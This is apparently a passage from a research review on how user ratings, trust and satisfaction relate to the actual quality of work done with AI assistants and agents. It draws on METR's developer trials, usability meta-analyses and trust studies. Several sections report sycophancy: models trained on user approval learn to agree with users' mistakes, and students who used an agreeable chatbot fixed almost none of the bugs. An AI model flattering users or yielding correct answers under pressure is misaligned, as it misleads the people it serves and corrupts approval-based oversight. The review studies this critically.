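Among sessions that produced travel plans with the highest quality score, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70.6-fold difference. Token use varied widely in all four tasks, and sessions with the same score often differed by a factor of ten or more.

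Whether a longer conversation went with better work depended on the task.

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Related work | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
| Data analysis | −0.13 |
| Visualisation | −0.48 |

In the related-work task, people may have used the extra conversation to add and refine material, in which case the index penalises them for something that improved the result. In the visualisation task, the students who talked longest may have been the ones who were stuck. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the index separately for each task, and they don't claim that shorter conversations are always better. If a session is meant to teach a student, for example, they suggest measuring quality by what the student can do afterwards.

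### Satisfaction fell with cost, and confidence rose

If a rating reflected both quality and cost, people would rate costlier sessions lower when the work was equally good. Imai and colleagues tested this with partial correlations between cost and each rating, holding quality fixed. The first three ratings in the table come from Collaborative Gym and the others from the visualisation task.

| Rating | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost, quality held fixed | Sessions |
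|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome quality | +0.14 | −0.04 | 155 |
| Communication | −0.09 | −0.14 | 41 |
| Satisfaction | +0.03 | −0.24 | 184 |
| Speed | −0.02 | −0.07 | 42 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | +0.13 | 42 |
| Confidence | 0.00 | +0.41 | 42 |

Only the correlations of cost with satisfaction and with confidence were statistically significant. People were less satisfied after higher-cost sessions but more confident in what they submitted. Imai and colleagues suggest that people treat a long conversation as a bad experience when they rate satisfaction and as an investment when they rate confidence. But the two ratings come from different people doing different tasks, so the task could also explain the difference. Asking both questions after the same sessions would settle this.

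The confidence result is more worrying. Students tended to be more confident after costlier sessions, although those sessions tended to produce worse charts and analyses. Confidence did not correlate with the quality of the students' work.

The other four results differ in how informative they are. The communication rating has about 42 sessions, and with that many a correlation has to reach roughly 0.3 to be significant. It could therefore have the same relation to cost as satisfaction does without the result being significant. The outcome rating, with 155 sessions, gives better evidence that any effect of cost is small.

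The ratings correlated much more strongly with one another than with rubric quality. Imai and colleagues report correlations for six pairs of ratings. Five were between 0.56 and 0.67, and the sixth, between speed and confidence, was 0.26. No rating correlated with rubric quality above 0.14. Common-method variance probably explains some of the correlation between ratings, since each person gave them all at once.

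### What the index misses

The low correlations with quality could mean that people misjudged their work or that the rubric missed what they wanted. The grading model is given only the original request and the final product. If a traveller mentions halfway through that they hate museums, and the agent removes three from the plan, the plan is better for the traveller, but the grading model lacks the information to recognise the improvement. Collaborative Gym included travel planning as a task because people have preferences that they leave out of their first request.

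The grading model also makes errors. Two researchers scored 60 Collaborative Gym sessions and all 42 visualisation sessions by hand. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 and 0.74, and with each other's at 0.81. Errors of that size weaken any measured correlation with quality, but not enough to hide a strong one. For the correlation between satisfaction and quality, correcting for the model's errors would raise the upper end of the plausible range only from about 0.17 to about 0.26.

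Token counts measure effort only roughly. They miss the work of checking every flight on the airline's website, and they include all of a long reply even if the user only skims it. Imai and colleagues repeated the ranking with other measures of effort, such as user tokens alone or the number of turns, and the rankings correlated at 0.70 or more. The exact formula therefore matters little, but all the alternatives count text or turns, and none measures thinking or checking.

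The index can also rank a bad plan above an excellent one. The paper doesn't give the averages or standard deviations, but suppose the travel plans have an average quality of 4 and an average token use of 12,000, with standard deviations of 1 and 12,000. The top-quality plan that took 60,324 tokens would score 1 − 4.03 = −3.03. A plan with a quality of 2 that took 854 tokens would score −2 + 0.93 = −1.07. A traveller would probably prefer the good plan, even if it took a long conversation. Imai and colleagues say their main findings hold when the weights on quality and token use change.

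The index also affects which agent behavior looks productive. Agents asked probing questions in 44% of their turns in the quarter of sessions with the highest index and 27% in the lowest quarter, and Imai and colleagues conclude that productive agents clarify early. But agents in both groups asked an average of 1.81 such questions per session. The percentages differ because short sessions score higher by construction, and the same number of questions takes up a larger share of a short session.

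The users' behaviour gives better evidence. Users corrected misunderstandings about 0.04 times per turn in the productive sessions, half as often as in the unproductive ones, and a difference in session length alone wouldn't produce that. An experiment that required some agents to ask their questions first could show whether early questions prevent the need for later corrections.

### Developers who thought they were faster

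People can misjudge how long their work takes, even though time is easier to measure than quality. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Imai and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

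In METR's study, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 80. Developers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. If METR had only asked them, it would have reported a substantial gain.

The 19% figure comes from a few developers using early-2025 tools, and it is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on developers. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

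METR thinks AI now speeds developers up, but it calls these data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The design had stopped working because developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to "no AI".

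Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, for an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds the four tasks because they believe AI is most useful there, METR can time only the other six and will measure a saving of 5%. Perceived usefulness has then biased the task measure. The bias would go the other way if AI only seemed to help on the withheld tasks, but METR considers its estimates likely to be too low.

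Newer tools also make task time harder to record. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Has the gap between belief and speed closed?

METR's later studies use other methods and measure slightly different things. In a January analysis, METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. The estimates ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 on the tasks for which they used it. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the real productivity gain was much lower, because doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't create ten times as much value.

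METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and the value of what they produced. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and, depending on the wording, 1.4 to 2 for value.

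METR gives reasons to doubt these self-reported answers. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The respondents also estimated their gain for March 2025, in the middle of the first trial, at a median factor of 1.3. That is hard to reconcile with a 19% slowdown, although the survey had different participants and was about value instead of time.

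METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest study, avoids the problem of chosen tasks by giving every participant the same one. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models make people faster at such a task than older ones do. The study compares the two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

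The 2025 slowdown has therefore probably become a speed-up of unknown size. The newer studies don't show whether people still overestimate the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to measure time and ask for estimates on the same tasks. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had collected both from the same people, its own 2025 trial.

### Agreement with wrong answers

The PARADISE method assumes that satisfied users got what they needed. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) tests this assumption on a modern assistant. Programmers used GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant to check whether a medical records program met requirements from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. A typical requirement is that the system protect the integrity of patients' electronic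 records. No automatic test can verify this, so two experts worked out the correct answers by hand.

For each requirement, the assistant assessed how far the program met it, explained why and pointed to the relevant code. Participants rated their agreement with each part of its answer from 1 to 4.

| Part of the answer | Match with the experts (0 to 1) | Average agreement (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
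| How far the program meets the requirement | 0.381 | 3.27 |
| Reasoning | 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Location in the code | 0.203 | 3.34 |

The first and last rows use F1, a score that is high only if the assistant finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. The middle row measures how close in meaning the assistant's explanation was to the experts', so 0.520 doesn't mean that 52% of the explanations were right. The location score may be too high, because the slides give averages of 0.151 and 0.142 for the two components of F1. If all three averages cover the same answers, F1 can't be higher than 0.147.

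Participants agreed with 91% to 94% of what the assistant told them. In one case, the requirement was a procedure for creating passwords, but the assistant cited a file that resets them, and the participant chose "strongly agree". The file name looked right, and the participant would have had to read the code to notice the mistake.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then fitted a PARADISE formula to 32 conversations, starting with 21 predictors of satisfaction. Three remained in the final formula: the average length of the assistant's replies (−0.58), the number of turns labelled "given data" (−0.49) and the number of turns in which the assistant took the initiative (+0.42). Task success was dropped, as the kappa coefficient had been in Walker and colleagues' 1998 tests.

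Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134, and 32 conversations are very few for choosing among 21 predictors, so this result doesn't establish that success had no effect on satisfaction. The reported values for task success also run up to 1.80, although a kappa can't exceed 1, so it is unclear what the predictor measured.

The second predictor also needs a different interpretation from the one Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues give, which is that people dislike it when an assistant dumps information on them. The label applied to 370 of the 406 turns, and the number of labeled turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns. The formula may only show that people were less satisfied after long conversations, which would match the satisfaction result from Collaborative Gym.

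The comparison between agreement and accuracy is much stronger evidence than the formula, because it doesn't depend on how the regression selects predictors. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to train an assistant to score well on their formula, because they expect this would make its wrong answers more convincing but no less frequent.

### When approval becomes the training target

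Developers already train language models on people's approval. Usually, people compare or rate replies, and the model learns to produce replies that would get high ratings. If people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the model learns to agree. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting tendency to flatter users and go along with their mistakes.

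The weight on approval matters here, as the weight on trust did for a robot. Suppose a user says something false. A reply that corrects them scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a reply that agrees scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If λ is the weight on approval, the correction totals 1 + 0.4λ and the agreement totals 0.9λ, so training favours agreement when λ is above 2.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts OpenAI's explanation that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

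The incident shows that approval can distort a model's training, but not how much the distortion harms users. Bo and colleagues measured that harm in an experiment with 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to fix two faulty programs that train a model to make predictions, and had 10 to 15 minutes and a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. The two were meant to behave alike when the student's idea was right.

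Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the model's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a significant difference (p = 0.003). The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions that contained a misconception and relied on their advice about equally often, but more of their reliance on the agreeable chatbot was over-reliance on useless advice.

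Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. With 24 people, the study could have missed a small difference in ratings, but not one as large as the gap in results. The effect was probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because students had to write down their guesses before talking to the chatbot, which gave it more mistakes to agree with.

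### Do people prefer the agreeable assistant?

Equal ratings would reward neither helpfulness nor sycophancy. To reward sycophancy, people would have to rate agreement higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people did, up to a point. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, a baseline with no special instructions, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

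The first two columns of the table come from automated tests. For the second column, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a different answer. The last column comes from an experiment in which 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5.

| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Improvement in emails |
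|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the sycophantic ones abandoned correct answers much more readily, and the accuracy-first version was best at keeping to them. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. A designer who relied on these ratings would therefore reject the accuracy-first version.

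Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and questions like the one about the four-day week have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The email task, where quality could have differed, showed no significant difference between the versions. Naveed and Fain suggest that this task may have been too easy for some participants. Bo and colleagues, by contrast, gave students a problem that they couldn't solve without good advice.

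More sycophancy did not raise ratings above the baseline. The baseline agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, so it may already have had most of the appeal of sycophancy.

Two other studies fit a curve that rises and then falls. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a sycophantic model 6% to 9% more than a non-sycophantic one and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, although it had made their judgement worse. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people evaluated replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, about personal and work conflicts. They rated neutral or supportive replies higher in quality than critical or flattering ones, and supportive replies as the warmest.

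People may therefore penalise flattery when they recognise it. Participants in the five-level study could tell support from excessive praise, but most students in Bo and colleagues' study didn't notice when the assistant simply agreed with their diagnosis. If people penalise only the flattery they notice, training on approval would reduce obvious flattery but leave the subtler agreement that caused harm in the debugging task.

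None of these experiments trained a model on its participants' ratings. The researchers instructed the models to be sycophantic, so the results show which behaviour training on ratings would reward, but not how much that training would increase it. The results also don't show whether an assistant has to give up approval to stay accurate. Researchers could test this by giving people a correct or an incorrect answer to the same hard problem, in either a warm or a blunt style, and collecting ratings before and after revealing which answers were right. If people rated warm corrections as highly as warm agreement, designers could fix much of the problem by changing the assistant's tone.

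## Pooled analyses: how closely ratings track performance

Ratings correlated with the score at 0.35 in the larger Hanabi experiment, but hardly at all with the quality of work done with language-model agents. Pooling many studies can show which result is more typical. Usability researchers did this years ago for ordinary software, using many of the same measures.

Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, requested the raw data from 386 published studies and obtained 73 usable sets. They sorted the measures into effectiveness (mostly error rates), efficiency (mostly time) and satisfaction (ratings and preferences), and scored them all so that higher is better.

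| Pair of measures | Studies | Average correlation | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | 0.247 | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | 0.196 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | 0.164 | 86% |

Effectiveness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The two kinds of task measure weren't closely correlated with each other either, so ratings alone don't explain the weak correlations.

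Even when ratings correlate weakly with performance across individual people, performance can differ noticeably between preferred systems and others. In the studies that recorded preferences, error rates were about 13% for the preferred interfaces and 18% for the others. An earlier review by Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy found that people preferred the system they performed best with in about three-quarters of 57 studies.

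Some studies asked people directly how accurate or fast they had been. Their answers correlated with measured accuracy at 0.22 on average across six studies, and with measured time at 0.30 across five. Hornbæk and Law overstate this result when they conclude that perceptions of a thing are generally uncorrelated with measures of it. Both averages are higher than the satisfaction correlations in the table, and they don't differ significantly from zero because they come from so few studies. The six accuracy correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80.

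### Why a second analysis found stronger correlations

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected data from 90 usability tests, mostly of commercial products. A typical task was to file an expense report. Completion, time, errors and satisfaction with each task correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.60 in absolute value. Satisfaction with the whole product, rated at the end of the test, correlated with the task measures at only 0.16 to 0.25.

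Sauro had earlier helped create the Single Usability Metric, which averages these kinds of measures. Hornbæk and Law thought the low correlations they found seriously weakened the case for the metric, while Sauro and Lewis thought the correlations they found supported it.

The timing of the rating seems to explain much of the disagreement, since most of Hornbæk and Law's satisfaction ratings probably came at the end. But timing has a smaller effect when the same people give both ratings. The table shows correlations with satisfaction, using each person's average over all tasks.

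| Task measure | After each task, all tests | At the end, all tests | After each task, same 325 people | At the end, same 325 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Time | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Errors | −0.45 | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.23 |

The two kinds of rating in the first two columns came from different sets of tests, so differences in the products or tasks may explain some of the gap. The last two columns avoid this problem, but they combine people from 13 studies whose tasks differed in length and difficulty.

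Ratings given after each task and at the end of the test differ in content as well as timing. After a task, participants typically rate their satisfaction with the time it took, while at the end they typically rate whether they would like to use the system frequently. The second answer can reasonably depend on events outside the test.

The strength of the correlation also depends on the level of aggregation. Sauro and Lewis found an average correlation of 0.42 over all pairs of measures when each data point was one person's attempt at one task, and 0.67 when each was a task, averaged over everyone who attempted it. Averaging removes some of the luck in individual attempts, but it also changes what the correlation measures. A correlation across tasks shows that people are less satisfied after harder tasks.

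All but four of the studies tested a single product, so they provide little evidence about whether people give higher ratings to the product they perform better with, which is what someone choosing between agents needs to know.

Pooling groups can appear to reverse a correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust correlated with agreement with the AI at 0.425 across all participants. Within the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlations were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. Both results can be right only if the groups differed greatly. If group differences explained equal shares of the variation in trust and in agreement, each share would have to be about 55%. That is a large effect for a change of explanation, so the signs may be a reporting error.

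The two analyses also used different task measures. Almost all of Sauro and Lewis's datasets recorded whether people completed the task, compared with about a fifth of Hornbæk and Law's. Hornbæk and Law found that efficiency correlated at 0.44 with avoiding mistakes along the way, such as wrong clicks, but at only 0.16 with avoiding errors in the finished result, which may not add any time to the task as a wrong click does. Sauro and Lewis add that people may not notice errors in the result, which would weaken the correlation between those errors and satisfaction. People may also fail to notice errors in much of the work they do with language-model agents.

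### How much noise can explain

Rearranging the correction for unreliable scales, applied earlier to the teamwork ratings, shows how much random error lowers a correlation. If reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If satisfaction and skill truly correlate at 0.5, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the task score a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32. Their apparent shared variation therefore falls from 25% to 10%.

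More reliable questionnaires raise the observed correlation only slightly. Hornbæk and Law found an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 for standard questionnaires and 0.74 for homemade ones, with some homemade ones as low as 0.21. In the example, going from 0.74 to 0.81 would raise the observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.32. The task score is the less reliable measure. There is a similar problem in psychology, where *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a pooled correlation of only 0.10 between self-reported self-control and tests of mental control, and notes that low reliability is mainly a problem with the tests.

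Researchers can make a task score more reliable by averaging it over more games. The formula for Cronbach's alpha applies to repeated games as well as to questionnaire items. If scores from separate games correlate at 0.3, a single game has a reliability of 0.3, but the average of three games has a reliability of 0.56.

Restricted range also weakens correlations, as in the Hanabi data without the random agent. When a study includes only part of the usual spread in performance,

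restricted r = u r / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where u is the standard deviation in the study divided by the usual one. Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.28.

Easy tasks limit how strongly completion can correlate with ratings. Sauro and Lewis had to leave some tasks out of certain calculations because everyone had completed them, and a measure that doesn't vary can't be correlated with anything. If 95% of people succeed and ratings follow a bell curve, the correlation can't exceed about 0.47, even if everyone who failed gave a lower rating than everyone who succeeded.

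A task can also be good for comparing conditions but poor for comparing people. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* explains that psychologists often design tasks to affect everyone in much the same way. This makes the difference between conditions clear but leaves little variation between people to correlate with questionnaire scores.

Hornbæk and Law found a correlation of 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.26. If the studies also had only 70% of the usual spread in performance, it would be about 0.36, and effectiveness would account for 13% of the variation in satisfaction instead of 3%. These assumptions are rough, but measurement error and restricted range would have to be much worse to hide a close relationship. Most of the remaining variation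 probably reflects real differences in what the two measure.

Noise also can't explain a consistent correlation in the wrong direction. In one experiment in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people rated how well they monitor their own thinking. The scale had an alpha of 0.86, but people who rated themselves higher tended to do worse on some tests of whether they could tell their right answers from wrong ones.

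### Trust and reliance

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance on automation, such as switching it on or accepting its advice. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from only six people. The average also depends heavily on one paper, which would supply about half the weight if the correlations were weighted by sample size.

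In the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Patton and Wickens call the average correlation "quite low". They also find that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when researchers made the automation more reliable.

In one experiment, trust didn't change at all. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the accuracy of the recommendations rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

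Average trust stayed level in both groups, so the ratings did not reflect the aid's change from chance to perfect accuracy. Reliance tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. The accuracy of people's final answers followed the aid's accuracy. Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback to judge their own performance, so trust might have followed accuracy if they had seen the right answers.

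The choice of trust scale also affects the correlation. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* compared several scales using 146 people whose first opinion differed from the AI's. Reliance had a correlation of 0.35 with trust in the advice, 0.24 with the older Trust in Automated Systems Survey and 0.07 with a general tendency to trust. The sample is too small to distinguish the first two correlations, but asking people whether they trust machines in general seems to be a poor substitute for asking about the system they are using.

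Two experiments on matching photographs of faces found at most a modest correlation between trust in an automated system and how much it helped people. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a ten-question score for trust in AI had an alpha of 0.84 but didn't correlate with how much people benefited from the system's advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* instead subtracted people's self-confidence from their trust in the system, and this difference correlated at 0.32 with how much the system improved their accuracy. Even the people who trusted the system were less accurate with its help than the system was alone (95%).

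### Trust and appropriate reliance

More reliance is useful only when the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance and kept 22 of 729 search results. Their review describes the measures but doesn't pool the experiments' findings.

Sixteen of the 22 experiments measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Twenty also used self-reports, most often of confidence (eight experiments) and less often of trust, mental demand, usefulness or understanding. Twenty experiments used novices, so the measures have had little testing with experts.

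Ten experiments used a newer pair of measures, which requires people to decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep the right answer when the AI was wrong.

Suppose two people each face 20 cases of the first kind and ten of the second. One accepts the advice in 18 of the first kind and eight of the second, and so scores 90% and 20%. The other accepts it in 12 and two, and scores 60% and 80%. Both gain ten correct answers overall, so final accuracy alone would not show that the first person accepted the advice nearly twice as often.

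Raees and Papangelis argue that people who trust a system highly may not rely on it appropriately, since they may trust it because it agrees with them. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, supports this. Doctors who trusted the system more were better at switching to its correct advice but worse at rejecting its incorrect advice. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two measures, but its test statistics imply correlations of 0.24 and −0.21, which would explain only about 6% and 4%. Trust seems to have made doctors more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it.

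Pooled results on team performance suggest that people are often poor at combining their own judgement with an AI's. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that includes recent generative AI, found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely between studies.

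These averages cover only performance, but they show why a usefulness rating can be ambiguous. Someone who calls the AI useful is probably right if the alternative is working alone, but may be wrong if it is letting the AI do the job.

### Measuring behaviour instead

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge an agent's explanations mainly by what people can do with them. Ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, and may depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Yet researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose.

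Gyevnar and Towers suggest finding faults in an agent by asking people to predict its next action, identify its goal or say what would change its decision. To evaluate teamwork, they suggest recording the score, the time taken and how often the partners get in each other's way. In their example game, a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons. A person playing the farmer might use the soldier's explanation to move closer to the soldier, freeing it to attack.

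These measures have weaknesses, most of which Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge. If the soldier has five possible moves, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and a good team may score well without using the explanations. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation. They don't test the measures in an experiment.

A behavioural measure can also test the wrong behaviour. An explanation that helps people predict an AI's decisions, as in one of the experiments with photographs of meals, may not help them make better decisions themselves.

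*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted students' outcomes better than a behavioural task did. One explanation it cites is that tasks measure people's best performance on one occasion, while questionnaires ask how they usually behave. The students all attended low-income schools, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

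Satisfaction and trust can also matter in themselves. Patton points out that someone who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and spend more time checking it, which could harm their other work. Two operators could rely on the automation equally but have very different experiences, which a record of their reliance would not show. Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings help show whether people will adopt a system and whether their beliefs about it match its performance.

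Some experiments measure willingness to continue as an outcome. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people said they were less likely to use an advisor again when the advice contained errors, and the errors accounted for about 15% of the variation in their answers. Researchers could also measure willingness through behaviour, as in the third Coins study.
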